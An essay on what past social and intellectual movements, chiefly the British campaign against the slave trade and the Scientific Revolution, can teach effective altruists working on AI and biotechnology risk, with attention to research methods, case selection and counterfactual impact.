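# What past social and intellectual movements can teach effective altruists about reducing technology risk

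## What effective altruists hope to learn from past movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many give to global health charities or campaign for farmed animals. Others work on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently damages its prospects. Their main worries are engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They are few, and their goals usually require governments, companies or whole professions to act differently. So they have looked for precedents in earlier movements that started small and eventually changed laws, institutions or habits of thought.

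### The turn towards technology risk

The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and that it first supported AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

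The funder compares causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to it) and tractability (how far more money would help). AI and biotechnology score well on neglectedness because companies that advance them are rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competing firms spend too little on safety. Many effective altruists also give great weight to the far future, so they consider a catastrophe that could cut it short very important.

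Tractability is harder to judge. Nobody can run a trial of catastrophe prevention, and Coefficient Giving accepts that it learns little from formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants when the goal is something like lowering the chance of a bioterrorist disaster. Past movements offer some evidence about tractability, since several were also small groups trying to change how a society handled a technology or an idea.

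### Terms

A *social movement* is a sustained, organised effort by many people outside formal power to change laws, institutions or norms. Movements can use an *inside game*, which seeks change through experts, officials, company staff and lobbying, and an *outside game*, which seeks it through public pressure such as protests, petitions, boycotts and elections. In the American civil rights movement, the inside game included the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, a coalition that pressed Congress for the Civil Rights Acts of 1960 and 1964. The outside game included the Freedom Riders, who rode buses into the segregated South in 1961.

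A *trigger event* is a sudden event that draws public attention to an issue and lets prepared groups grow fast. When police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks in December 1955, local activists had already discussed a bus boycott and were able to start one within days. *Political opportunity* means conditions outside a movement's control, such as divided elites or a friendly government, that make success more likely. The 1964 election, for example, gave President Lyndon Johnson large majorities in Congress, which made it easier to pass the Voting Rights Act a year later. The *radical flank effect* is the way a movement's more extreme groups help or harm its moderate ones. On one common reading, Malcolm X made Martin Luther King look reasonable to deal with. Extreme groups can also hurt moderate ones, and the Commons Library's *Protest movements*, by Social Change Lab researchers,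 warns that people cannot simply cite the effect to justify violent protest.

An *intellectual movement* is a collective effort, mainly among scholars and officials, to establish a set of ideas or methods. Neoliberalism, which promoted free markets, is one example. Such movements often depend on *field-building*, which means creating the jobs, courses, journals, meetings and funding that let a new area of work grow. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes how the Hastings Center helped build bioethics by hiring researchers, organising workshops and starting what soon became the field's leading journal. A *moratorium* is a temporary halt to an activity, either agreed or imposed. In 1974, for example, biologists called for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments.

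Effective altruists most want to know a past movement's *counterfactual impact*, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the movement. This is also the hardest thing to learn from a history book. For civil rights, it means asking whether Congress would have outlawed segregation anyway, and if so, how many years later.

### Who has searched the history, and why

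GiveWell's staff wanted to know what philanthropy, their own field, had achieved before they advised anyone on what it might achieve next, but they found very little to read. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* cites one exception, a casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation projects since 1900. In 2013 the staff considered commissioning their own studies. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project* lists ideas for these, including a list of 20 major successes, a list of 20 major failures, and long case studies of who had opposed each change and what besides philanthropy had brought it about.

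The historian Benjamin Soskis began consulting on the project in early 2013. The commissioned work in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy: Work We've Commissioned* (2022) did not include the list of failures, but it covered topics including American health reform, marriage equality, nuclear nonproliferation and the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

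*An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* (Soskis, 2015) describes how hard it is to establish counterfactual impact. Nearly everyone Soskis interviewed about the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, was fairly certain that philanthropy had helped to pass it, but found it very hard to say which initiative or moment had mattered. Soskis thinks this problem may be general, because more groups work on more important laws, which makes it harder for any one group to show that it made the difference. The literature also tends to credit the advocates who campaigned at the end and overlook the funders who laid the groundwork decades earlier. Effective altruists who want to copy what worked in a very large change are therefore studying the cases where it is least clear what worked.

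Animal advocates studied past movements with less money. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities much as GiveWell assesses others, started a project in 2014 and published studies of children's rights, fat activism, environmentalism and the British campaign against slavery. An intern wrote each one, usually in three months. The organisation planned to collect cases and then look for shared patterns, but it dropped the project while setting its priorities for 2018, before comparing them. It judged the studies uneven, and said it should have chosen subjects more strategically, consulted more experts and made better use of the existing literature.

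The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups, took similar work further. Its researcher Jamie Harris had found academic research a poor fit for campaigners. In *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, Harris (2019) wrote that historians mostly want to document and understand the past and are wary of drawing lessons for the present, while sociologists often care more about refining theory than about which tactics work. The institute's case studies rely mostly on the same historians and sociologists, but add a separate list of strategic implications.

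Social Change Lab, a research group, mainly studies protest. It reviewed the academic literature, consulted experts, and found that nonviolence, large numbers and a favourable context, including luck, help protests win, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *What determines the success of movements today*. It has more recently added AI safety to its work on climate and animal campaigns. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report on AI safety, said in the news site Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement* that the climate movement is a useful model because both causes deal with things too terrifying to contemplate. The lesson she drew was tactical diversity, with some groups working on broad public opinion and others on specific demands.

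Rose Hadshar spent three months working part-time on the history of social movements and published a list of research questions in March 2022. Hadshar's four reasons for studying this history are the broadest statement of what effective altruists hope to learn from it. The history might help them do good by showing why other movements succeeded or failed. It might help them monitor the risk of doing harm, since EA seeks power and influence and some earlier groups that did so had very bad effects. It might also reveal blind spots. Finally, movements such as environmentalism are a large part of how society now works, so studying them helps people understand the world.

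The concern with harm makes the most practical difference because it changes which history is worth reading. Someone looking for tactics will study successful movements, while someone worried about harm will ask about the worst things people did in the name of an influential philosophy, or how Marxism changed as it spread. The person worried about harm may learn most from a movement that got everything it asked for.

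*Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, by Michael Aird, describes a recurring pattern in this research, in which effective altruists with no training in history write a fairly brief analysis, other people find it interesting and possibly base big decisions on it, and nobody follows up in more depth. Aird accepted that the Sentience Institute's studies were probably an exception.

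### How they chose their cases

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's study of young fields, acknowledged choosing them mostly by two criteria: how closely a field's early years resembled AI-risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and whether good sources on its history were available. Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly. Both criteria are sensible, but the first favoured small academic and advocacy fields, because AI risk in 2016 was an obscure research topic with a few funders. Readers interested in mass campaigns, or in a technology that already earns its makers billions, need other cases.

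Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* describes a focus on cases that seem at first glance to be strong examples of major impact. Such cases can show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of what causes success. Even if nine out of ten successful campaigns held mass rallies, the rallies might not have helped, since losing campaigns may have held them just as often. However, failed movements leave fewer traces. In the forum discussion *Do you have any ideas about how to make progress*, one contributor named the Scientific Revolution, Nazism and the major religions as easy examples of widely successful movements, and suggested that just compiling a collection of failed ones would make a good project for a young researcher.

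Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, tried to choose movements comparable to farmed animal advocacy. The paper lists features that affect how well a movement's lessons apply elsewhere, including how recent the movement is, how powerful and well-resourced it is, and whether its intended beneficiaries lead it. Farmed animals cannot campaign for themselves, so the Sentience Institute gave priority to movements led by allies and left out American civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence, three of the precedents activists cite most.

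Harris uses Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, to show how learning from past movements can go wrong. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and its handbook cited the suffragettes, the civil rights movement and Indian independence. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably won one of its three demands. Harris suggests that these precedents may have misled the group, because people fighting for their own rights led those movements, while environmentalists mostly speak for others. This is plausible, but several other explanations would also fit a single disappointing case. It is also unclear how the explanation applies to AI risk, since everyone alive would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but hardly anyone feels like a member of an oppressed group because of the risk.

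Comparing many cases should help. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris 2021) puts little weight on any single case and more on patterns that recur across movements and settings. Harris scored each movement on 43 measures, then checked whether movements that ranked high on one measure also tended to rank high on another. Forty-three measures make 903 possible pairs, and with only a small set of movements to compare, some pairs will correlate by chance. Harris did not test them all, left out some significant results that looked especially misleading, and used the statistics as one input among several. The correlations are best treated as suggestions for further research.

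### Strategy or circumstance

These arguments over method stem from a disagreement about why movements succeed. Some people think movements succeed through strategy, which later groups can study and reuse, while others think success depends mainly on circumstances that nobody can copy.

Research on strategy seems to give conflicting advice. Harris concluded from comparisons within movements that change is likelier when credible professionals and institutions argue for it before a campaign seeks broad participation, which favours working with insiders while a cause is young. But in Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. The two findings may be compatible, though either could mislead a campaigner who relied on it alone. Harris was writing about the order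 in which things should happen, and the 69% of academics who called disruption effective were judging issues that already had high public awareness and support.

In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* (JamesÖz, 2025), James Özden of Social Change Lab argues that people can find a past movement to support almost any strategy. Believers in disruption cite the Freedom Riders, believers in lobbying cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, and believers in technology cite the contraceptive pill, whose development the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded. Few mention the times their method failed. Özden concludes that for almost every issue nobody knows which strategy is most effective, and that context probably matters more than precedent.

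The commenter D0TheMath thought this too humble, arguing that the structure of the problem can explain why a movement succeeded. Civil disobedience suited the civil rights movement because the laws it broke punished harmless acts, such as sitting in a certain seat, with ugly violence. Footage of peaceful people breaking those laws showed what was wrong with the laws. Climate activists who throw soup at a Van Gogh don't expose an unjust law. On this view, later movements can borrow a strategy if they copy the mechanism that made it work, not just its outward form. Michael Dickens, who had reviewed the research on protest, replied that the evidence on whether the soup-throwing backfires was very weak and, if anything, pointed to a positive effect.

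Özden pointed to timing. The founders of Extinction Rebellion had run very similar campaigns a year before its launch without much success, and then the same sort of campaign spread around the world. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, said there was no great literature to follow. Elmore instead relied on a personal reading of the AI landscape and expected local conditions to matter more than any generally best approach.

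The fullest attempt to weigh the two expectations is Harris (2019), *How tractable is changing the course of history*. Harris asked how much a small group of thoughtful people can change history in the direction they intend, and compared their influence with that of long-term trends, luck, and decisions that outsiders can hardly affect, such as those a politician makes after talking with a single adviser. The cases included the First World War, the French Revolution, the industrial revolution and American environmentalism. Harris concluded, with qualifications, that such a group can change history as it intends. Sociologists find that movements have effects, but usually only where public opinion or political allies already support them. The evidence is not strong, since it moved the views of the work's two main participants in opposite directions. Harris came to put more weight on luck and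 unpredictable decisions, which leave less room for planning, while the editor, Jacy Reese, became slightly more confident that deliberate effort matters, partly because historians agreed less than expected that the big events had been inevitable.

Still, history can help test these expectations because they lead to different predictions. If a movement's success depends mostly on strategy, the same method should succeed in several countries and decades, and a group that changes its method should get different results even if conditions stay the same. If success depends mostly on circumstances, a group using one method should fail for years and then win when a government falls or a disaster gets heavy news coverage. Countries with weak movements should also often adopt the same reforms as countries with strong ones.

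Open Philanthropy took an intermediate position from its own reading, which is that a funder can help a young field grow even when no political opportunity is in sight. A funder who does this is betting that an opening will come and that people with worked-out proposals will be able to use it. If that is right, prepared groups should do better after a trigger event than unprepared groups facing a similar event.

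## How much one campaign can prove: the British movement against the slave trade

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an Act to end slavery in most of the empire. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, used the campaign as a central example in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that it was "a hopeful lesson". But historians have argued for eighty years about why the campaign succeeded, and what it can teach other movements depends on which explanation is right.

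### From Quaker meetings to a national campaign

Quakers are a Protestant group that rejects war, but many early Quakers in America owned slaves. A few objected that slavery relied on violence and encouraged pride and luxury, and the argument went on for decades because the Quakers had no clergy who could silence them. Historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006), told the 80,000 Hours podcast that location mattered too. The objectors won in Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but the economy did not depend on it, but other Quakers quickly shut them down in Barbados, where the economy depended on slavery.

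The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies spread concern about slavery beyond the Quakers. When colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of the people they enslaved. British writers called the rebels hypocrites, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone. But in Brown's account, the quarrel led people who had accepted slavery as a fact of life to see it as something people could be blamed for, so opposing it became a way to show virtue.

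English Quakers petitioned the House of Commons against the trade in 1783. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), a study for the Sentience Institute, reports that politicians praised their compassion and did nothing. Six Quakers then lobbied MPs, clergy and bankers for three years, and met mostly indifference. They belonged to a small, marginal sect, so they looked for Anglicans to speak for them. One was Granville Sharp, who had fought court cases on behalf of black people in England. Another was Thomas Clarkson, a divinity student who had entered a Cambridge essay competition on slavery just to win it, and was so disturbed by his research that he gave up other plans.

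Sharp wanted the new committee to demand the end of slavery itself. The others preferred to attack only the trade, because a ban on it would not interfere with colonial legislatures or confiscate anyone's property. Slaves in the West Indies died in such numbers that planters relied on new captives. These members also expected that a ban would force planters to treat the people they already held much better, and that slavery would wither or become easy to abolish.

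Clarkson went to the slaving ports of Bristol and Liverpool to find witnesses, and he toured the country with shackles from the ships. He travelled more than 35,000 miles, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. He also collected evidence of how many British sailors died on the voyages. Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery* describes this evidence as a way to reach audiences who felt little for Africans. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced the campaign's emblem, a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", and supporters wore it on hairpins and cufflinks.

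Manchester sold cloth to the slave ships, yet about 11,000 people there, a fifth of the town, signed a petition against the trade. The petition's organisers then wrote to the chief magistrate of every major town and advertised it in newspapers. In 1788 Parliament received more petitions on the slave trade than on all other subjects combined. The *Gentleman's Magazine*, which had not mentioned slavery in 1787, mentioned it 68 times the next year. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano published widely read attacks on the trade, but Anthis and Anthis found no record that the white committee planned strategy with them.

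### Defeat, war and two Acts

Parliament first passed a modest law, in 1788, limiting how many people a slave ship could carry. William Wilberforce, a Tory MP and friend of Prime Minister William Pitt, led the campaign for a full ban, but lost by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. Abolitionists responded with a boycott of slave-grown sugar and aimed their leaflets mainly at women, who did most of the household shopping. About 300,000 people joined and sales fell by a third, according to New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007). In 1792 about 400,000 people signed 519 petitions to Parliament. The National Library of Scotland counts 185 from Scotland. The Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually, but the Lords postponed the matter.

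Then the French Revolution turned violent and Britain went to war with France. Mass petitions now looked dangerous to the government, especially when they came from places like Sheffield, where workers were starting to organise politically. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes that popular support could hurt the cause by frightening ministers. The campaign made little progress for more than a decade.

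The campaign revived when Pitt died in 1806. The new ministry included Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who had long favoured abolition but had come to office for other reasons. The ministry lasted about a year, and abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members could agree on.

Slavery did not die out as the committee had hoped. Abolitionists spent years pressing for a register of slaves and for milder treatment, but the planters conceded little. A new Anti-Slavery Society formed in 1823, and by the early 1830s campaigners were demanding immediate emancipation. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that about one in five British men over 15 signed a petition for immediate emancipation in 1833. The Act passed that year turned enslaved people in the West Indies into "apprentices", who still had to work for their former owners until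 1838. It gave the owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's GDP, and gave the enslaved people nothing. The state finished paying off the resulting debt in 2015.

### Why did Parliament act?

The historian Eric Williams explained abolition in economic terms in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for early British industry. As industry grew, he said, the sugar colonies became less profitable and less important, and manufacturers turned against the trade monopolies that protected the planters. On this view, Parliament gave up a trade Britain no longer needed, and modern campaigners have little to learn from Clarkson's travels.

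Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the trade, and that public pressure forced the country to act against its economic interest. British ships carried more than half of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies in the West Indies grew more than half of the world's sugar in 1805. After a decade of debate, the New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. Brown adds that no slaveholders in the Americas are known to have given up slavery because it had become unprofitable. By one estimate, Britain's efforts against slavery and the slave trade cost a total of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

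Williams's claim about falling profits has fared badly. His other claim, that sugar mattered less and less to people with growing power, has held up better, since a trade can stay profitable and still lose political support. Figueroa and Fouka tested something close to this using about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833. They used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow, so that they wouldn't confuse the effects of industry with its causes. The places that industrialised petitioned more. On a Manchester petition of 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories whose occupations are known, and they tended to sign early. About 30% of MPs with merchant interests in 1833 had links to slave ownership, but only one manufacturer did. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already disliked slavery and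 had little to lose by ending it.

They also found that MPs' votes in 1833 did not depend on how strongly their constituencies supported abolition. This counts against the simple explanation that petitions worked by making MPs afraid of their voters. It does not rule out a national mood that affected all MPs at once, because comparing constituencies cannot detect one.

Brown asks why there was a campaign at all. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown's interview with the magazine Asterisk, argues that people had known for centuries that slavery was wrong but carried on as before, much as people who accept the case against eating meat still eat it. The American war created the conditions for a movement by dividing an elite that had kept quiet about slavery while all its members benefited. People joined for mixed reasons. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and the young Clarkson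 wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think these motives made them insincere.

Brown's claim that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen, is narrower than many people who cite it suppose. Brown thinks the birth of the movement was unlikely, but that once it existed and every generation of politicians had to argue about slavery, some law against the trade or slavery became far more likely. Brown also says that nobody can prove or disprove this.

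80,000 Hours summarises one argument that abolition was contingent: if it had been inevitable, history should contain several independent movements, and it contains only one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Britain spread abolition by example, diplomacy and naval force, and nobody can know whether other countries would otherwise have started their own movements later. Vermont banned slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began to phase it out in 1780, and Massachusetts ended it in 1783, all before the London committee met, though the American Revolution and Quaker activism influenced events on both sides of the Atlantic. The long absence of any movement suggests that abolition needed unusual conditions, but it is little evidence of how often those conditions would have produced a movement.

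MacAskill took from Brown the idea of a "moment of plasticity", when a society's values could have settled in several different ways, and suggested that the present may be another. The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of what activists chose to do. If the movement succeeded mainly because of its timing, campaigners most need to recognise an opening, and a brilliant campaign twenty years earlier would have failed.

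Other critics think both accounts focus on the wrong people. In 1791 enslaved people rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill praises eccentric moralists and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution. *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* goes further and gives enslaved people the central role in their own liberation. The complaint is partly unfair to MacAskill, who credits "enslaved rebels" among others and notes that an uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince MPs that slavery endangered the colonies. Revolt alone can't explain why Parliament acted when it did, because enslaved people had been rebelling for centuries. But by 1831 a lobby in London was ready to argue that emancipation was the safer course,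 and a rebellion could help its case in a way that earlier ones could not.

### Four faults of inference

The most basic mistake people tend to make when drawing lessons from a case like this is to look only at successes. Jacques-Pierre Brissot founded a French abolition society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it eight years later, and it lasted until 1848. French abolitionists had less status than the British ones, and the revolutions in France and Haiti linked their cause with bloodshed. Someone who studied only the London committee would credit its ideas and methods, which the French could borrow, and miss the advantages of higher status and political calm. The British abolitionists also had failures. Sharp and others backed a colony for poor black Londoners in Sierra Leone without checking reports that the land was fertile,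 and more than a quarter of the settlers died within four months.

It is also easy to mistake sequence for cause. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, ruled that an owner could not force a man named James Somerset onto a ship out of England. The case looks like the start of the movement because it came first and newspapers covered it closely, but the movement began fifteen years later. Anthis and Anthis cite a historian's judgement that two years after the ruling only a tiny minority of Britons openly opposed slavery, and they found only one brief mention of the case in Parliament's debates on emancipation.

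It is easy to make the same mistake about Benjamin Lay. Lay was a Quaker who once came to a meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a hollowed-out Bible containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed the worshippers like blood. MacAskill, who keeps a picture of Lay on his desk, admires Lay's willingness to endure ridicule. The Quakers disowned Lay, and in 1758 they barred slaveholders from positions of authority. Lay may have helped bring about that change, but so may John Woolman, a better-known Quaker who stressed equality and avoided confronting slaveholders directly. We can't tell from the order of events how much either man contributed.

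A third mistake is to ignore outside conditions. Britain had an active antislavery lobby for nearly all of the fifty years after 1787, and the public mostly supported it, but control of the government changed. Parliament received far more petitions in 1792 than in 1788, yet the petitions still failed. The ban of 1807 followed a change of ministry that had nothing to do with slavery. This fits Open Philanthropy's bet that prepared groups can use openings they did not create, but the case contains no unprepared group for comparison. Historians also disagree about which openings mattered. Brown thinks the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, produced a Parliament much more open to emancipation. Harris points out that the Sentience Institute's study cites a historian who thought the 1833 Act would have passed without the Reform Act.

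Lastly, campaigners can copy a tactic but not the context in which it worked. Petitions suited Britain in the 1780s because most people had no vote and few other ways to reach Parliament, and Parliament had never seen petitions on such a scale. Signing also required almost no sacrifice. The plantations were an ocean away, and Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham finding it easy to get signatures. A petition today has no such novelty. If its signers would have to give up something they use or earn money from, they may be harder to find, and politicians will learn something different from their signatures. The £20 million paid to the owners also depended on its context. It worked partly because British elites cared so much about property that they would not accept emancipation without compensation.

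### How the Sentience Institute weighs the case

Careful readers can take opposite advice from the same campaign. An article from The Open University advises people who want to abolish prisons not to copy the British abolitionists, because their movement was led from above and did not listen to former slaves. Anthis and Anthis, writing for campaigners against animal farming, found much worth copying.

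Anthis and Anthis relied mainly on one book, *Bury the Chains*, and checked and extended it with other histories and parliamentary records. About 61% of their study is history, which readers can accept even if they reject the lessons. They also list similarities and differences between the antislavery movement and campaigns against animal farming, and sort the differences by whether they make animal farming harder to abolish, make it easier, or could do either.

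The institute words its lessons with different degrees of confidence instead of scoring them, and tells readers to judge them alongside other evidence. Harris acknowledges that the study does not try to determine which of the apparently necessary causes mattered most. Kelly Anthis tried to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise where no historian had considered it, for example by separating the effect of the Haitian revolution from that of slave revolts in general. The revolution seemed to do major damage to Britain's slave economy, while ordinary revolts were so frequent that people in Britain could ignore them. Harris says such guesses should at least fit with logistics, known history, theory and statistics.

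Some of the study's lessons seem sound. It advises campaigners to put political change ahead of changing what individuals buy, and to use a boycott only when it has one clear symbol, such as sugar, and supports a political demand. This advice is consistent with the history of the sugar boycott, which did not end the trade or slavery by itself.

Another lesson is that small reforms build momentum instead of complacency if campaigners present them as steps towards abolition and don't exaggerate how much they help the victims, and if the industry fails to carry them out fully. This resembles what happened after the weak shipping law of 1788. But all three conditions come from one country's experience, so they are closer to a description of it than to a general rule. Only other cases could show which of the conditions are needed.

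The study also recommends choosing a large intermediate goal that the public will accept, as the committee did when it attacked the trade and left slavery alone. The committee won a ban on the trade, but slavery lasted another generation, and the wider Atlantic trade did not shrink for long. MacAskill notes that traders carried off more Africans in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. The intermediate goal may still have been the best one available, because it gave the movement a victory and a public following. But campaigners who adopt this strategy should know that the committee was wrong about what the ban would lead to.

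Harris's later search for patterns across movements can make up for the weakness of a single case only if the cases are reasonably independent, and many of them are not. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison visited the British leaders to learn from them. Brown says that the nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery. When a later movement uses the same tactics as an earlier one, it may have inherited them rather than found that they worked.

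## The Scientific Revolution

The Scientific Revolution was a change in how Europeans studied nature between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries. At the start, most university scholars learned about nature from Aristotle and other ancient writers. By the end, scholars relied much more on observation, experiment and mathematics, and Isaac Newton had used one set of laws to explain both falling objects and the orbits of the planets. This came before the antislavery campaign, so the people involved can't have copied their methods from the abolitionists. They also wanted to change what educated people accepted as a good reason to believe something, which no Parliament could do by passing a law.

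### Was it a movement?

The sociologist Steven Shapin opened a book on the period by writing "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". He describes instead "a diverse array of cultural practices" for understanding, explaining and controlling nature, in a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Scientific Revolution*. An astronomer, an alchemist and an anatomist of 1620 had different methods and aims, and none knew they were taking part in a revolution.

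The name "Scientific Revolution" came much later than the events it describes. Secord, in *Against revolutions* (2024), traces its popularity to historians at Columbia University in the 1920s, who thought people should study the past only to shape the present. Their account soon reached millions of American students through textbooks. One of its main purposes was to show that changes in ideas came before changes in the economy. Because the people who popularized the story wanted it to teach a lesson, there is reason to be a little wary when drawing lessons from it.

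The historian David Wootton defends the revolution in *The Invention of Science*, which The Spectator describes as a series of attacks on historians of science, including Shapin. According to Publishers Weekly, Wootton dates the revolution from 1572, when the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star in a sky that Aristotle had thought unchanging, to 1704, when Newton published his book on light. Wootton argues that new observations disproved old theories. Galileo's telescope, for example, showed Venus going through a full set of phases like the moon's, which was impossible in Ptolemy's ancient system.

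A London Review of Books review of Wootton's *The Invention of Science* praises its account of how evidence won people over, but rejects its claim that a few outsiders defeated a backward establishment. Several early members of the Royal Society, England's new scientific society, had been professors at Oxford. Jesuit teachers, often remembered as enemies of the new science, worked Galileo's results into their traditional courses. In a London School of Economics thesis, Koschnick also finds that teachers at Oxford and Cambridge partly steered English science.

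Neither side thinks anyone planned the whole change. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who gives ideas a large role in it, writes in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017) that Europe's success came from "neither design nor intent". But some of the people involved did organise. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) defines such a movement as organised collective action, lasting for a limited time, on behalf of a fairly coherent programme that conflicts with what most people in a field expect. A group of Englishmen who took their programme from Francis Bacon fits that definition, though Europe as a whole does not.

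### From Bacon to the Royal Society

Bacon was a lawyer who became Lord Chancellor under James I, and he made no important discoveries himself. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) and *Novum Organum* (1620) he argued that scholars should stop disputing ancient texts, collect observations, test them by experiment and work up slowly to general laws. His purpose was practical, since he thought people could control nature only by understanding it. Spolaore's review of Mokyr's work quotes his line "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed." Bacon's unfinished story *New Atlantis* describes an island with a large research institute called Salomon's House. Some of its staff travel abroad to collect books and experiments, some try new experiments, and others look for useful applications.

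Bacon's readers could draw on an existing network, the Republic of Letters, in which scholars across Europe exchanged letters and books. Mokyr (2017), in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, explains how its informal rules rewarded sharing. Whoever announced a discovery first got the credit, but could not stop others from using it. Credit built a reputation, which led to pensions and posts, so a scholar who kept a discovery secret usually gained nothing. Scholars also valued fame for its own sake. Anthonie van Leeuwenhoek, a prosperous draper in Delft, sent the Royal Society reports in Dutch of what he saw through his microscopes, and had his membership engraved on his tombstone.

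In London, Samuel Hartlib tried to turn Bacon's ideas into a public service. He had come from the Baltic port of Elbing in the 1620s, and through the civil wars he copied and forwarded letters about farming, medicine, schools and chemistry. His circle included the Scottish minister John Dury, who hoped to reunite the Protestant churches, and the young Robert Boyle, a rich aristocrat who became the leading English experimenter of his day. Hartlib asked for a state-funded "Office of Address" where anyone could share or look up useful knowledge. Parliament gave him some money but never properly set up the office. He lost his support when the monarchy returned in 1660, and died poor two years later.

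The Royal Society had better luck with its timing. In November 1660, a few months after Charles II took the throne, twelve men including Boyle and the architect Christopher Wren met at Gresham College in London and agreed to form a society for experiments. Origins' *The Society That Started It All* notes Bacon's influence on them. The king granted a charter in 1662 and a fuller one in 1663. The charters let the Society own property, choose its own members, license books for printing and write to foreigners about science, but brought it almost no money. Members owed a shilling a week, and many fell behind.

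Many members were wealthy amateurs. Christianity Today's *Christian Virtuosi* (2002) lists a wind-gun, a coconut and an ostrich egg among the objects one of them gave to the Society. But in 1662 the Society also appointed a curator of experiments, Robert Hooke, whose job was to show something new at its meetings. In 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, partly hoping to earn a living from it. The journal publicly recorded who had reported what and when, which made it safer for scholars to share results early.

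### Rules for agreeing on facts

*Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by Shapin and the historian Simon Schaffer, explains how the new experimenters persuaded each other. Its main case is the pump that Hooke built for Boyle in the late 1650s, which drew the air out of a glass globe. A candle inside the globe went out, a bird died, and the mercury in a barometer fell. Hardly anyone else had such a machine, so Boyle had to convince people who had not seen the experiments.

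Boyle performed experiments in front of several witnesses of good standing and sometimes named them, much as a court would want more than one witness. He wrote long reports with detailed engravings, and described failed experiments, so that readers could feel they had watched. Shapin and Schaffer call this "virtual witnessing". Boyle also separated matters of fact, such as the mercury falling in an experiment, from his opinions about their cause. Everyone present could agree on what had happened even if they disagreed about why. He thought people should criticise a rival's findings without attacking the rival.

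The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought Robert Boyle's witnessed air-pump experiments were a poor way to reach the truth. He pointed out that the pump leaked, so it could not prove anything about empty space, and that the witnesses were a select group, not the public. He also thought that knowledge meant knowing causes, and that a private group claiming to settle questions could threaten the peace. Some of these criticisms were fair. Shapin and Schaffer found that people who tried to build their own pumps in the 1660s rarely succeeded unless they had seen one working, so even Boyle's long descriptions were not enough for someone to check his results.

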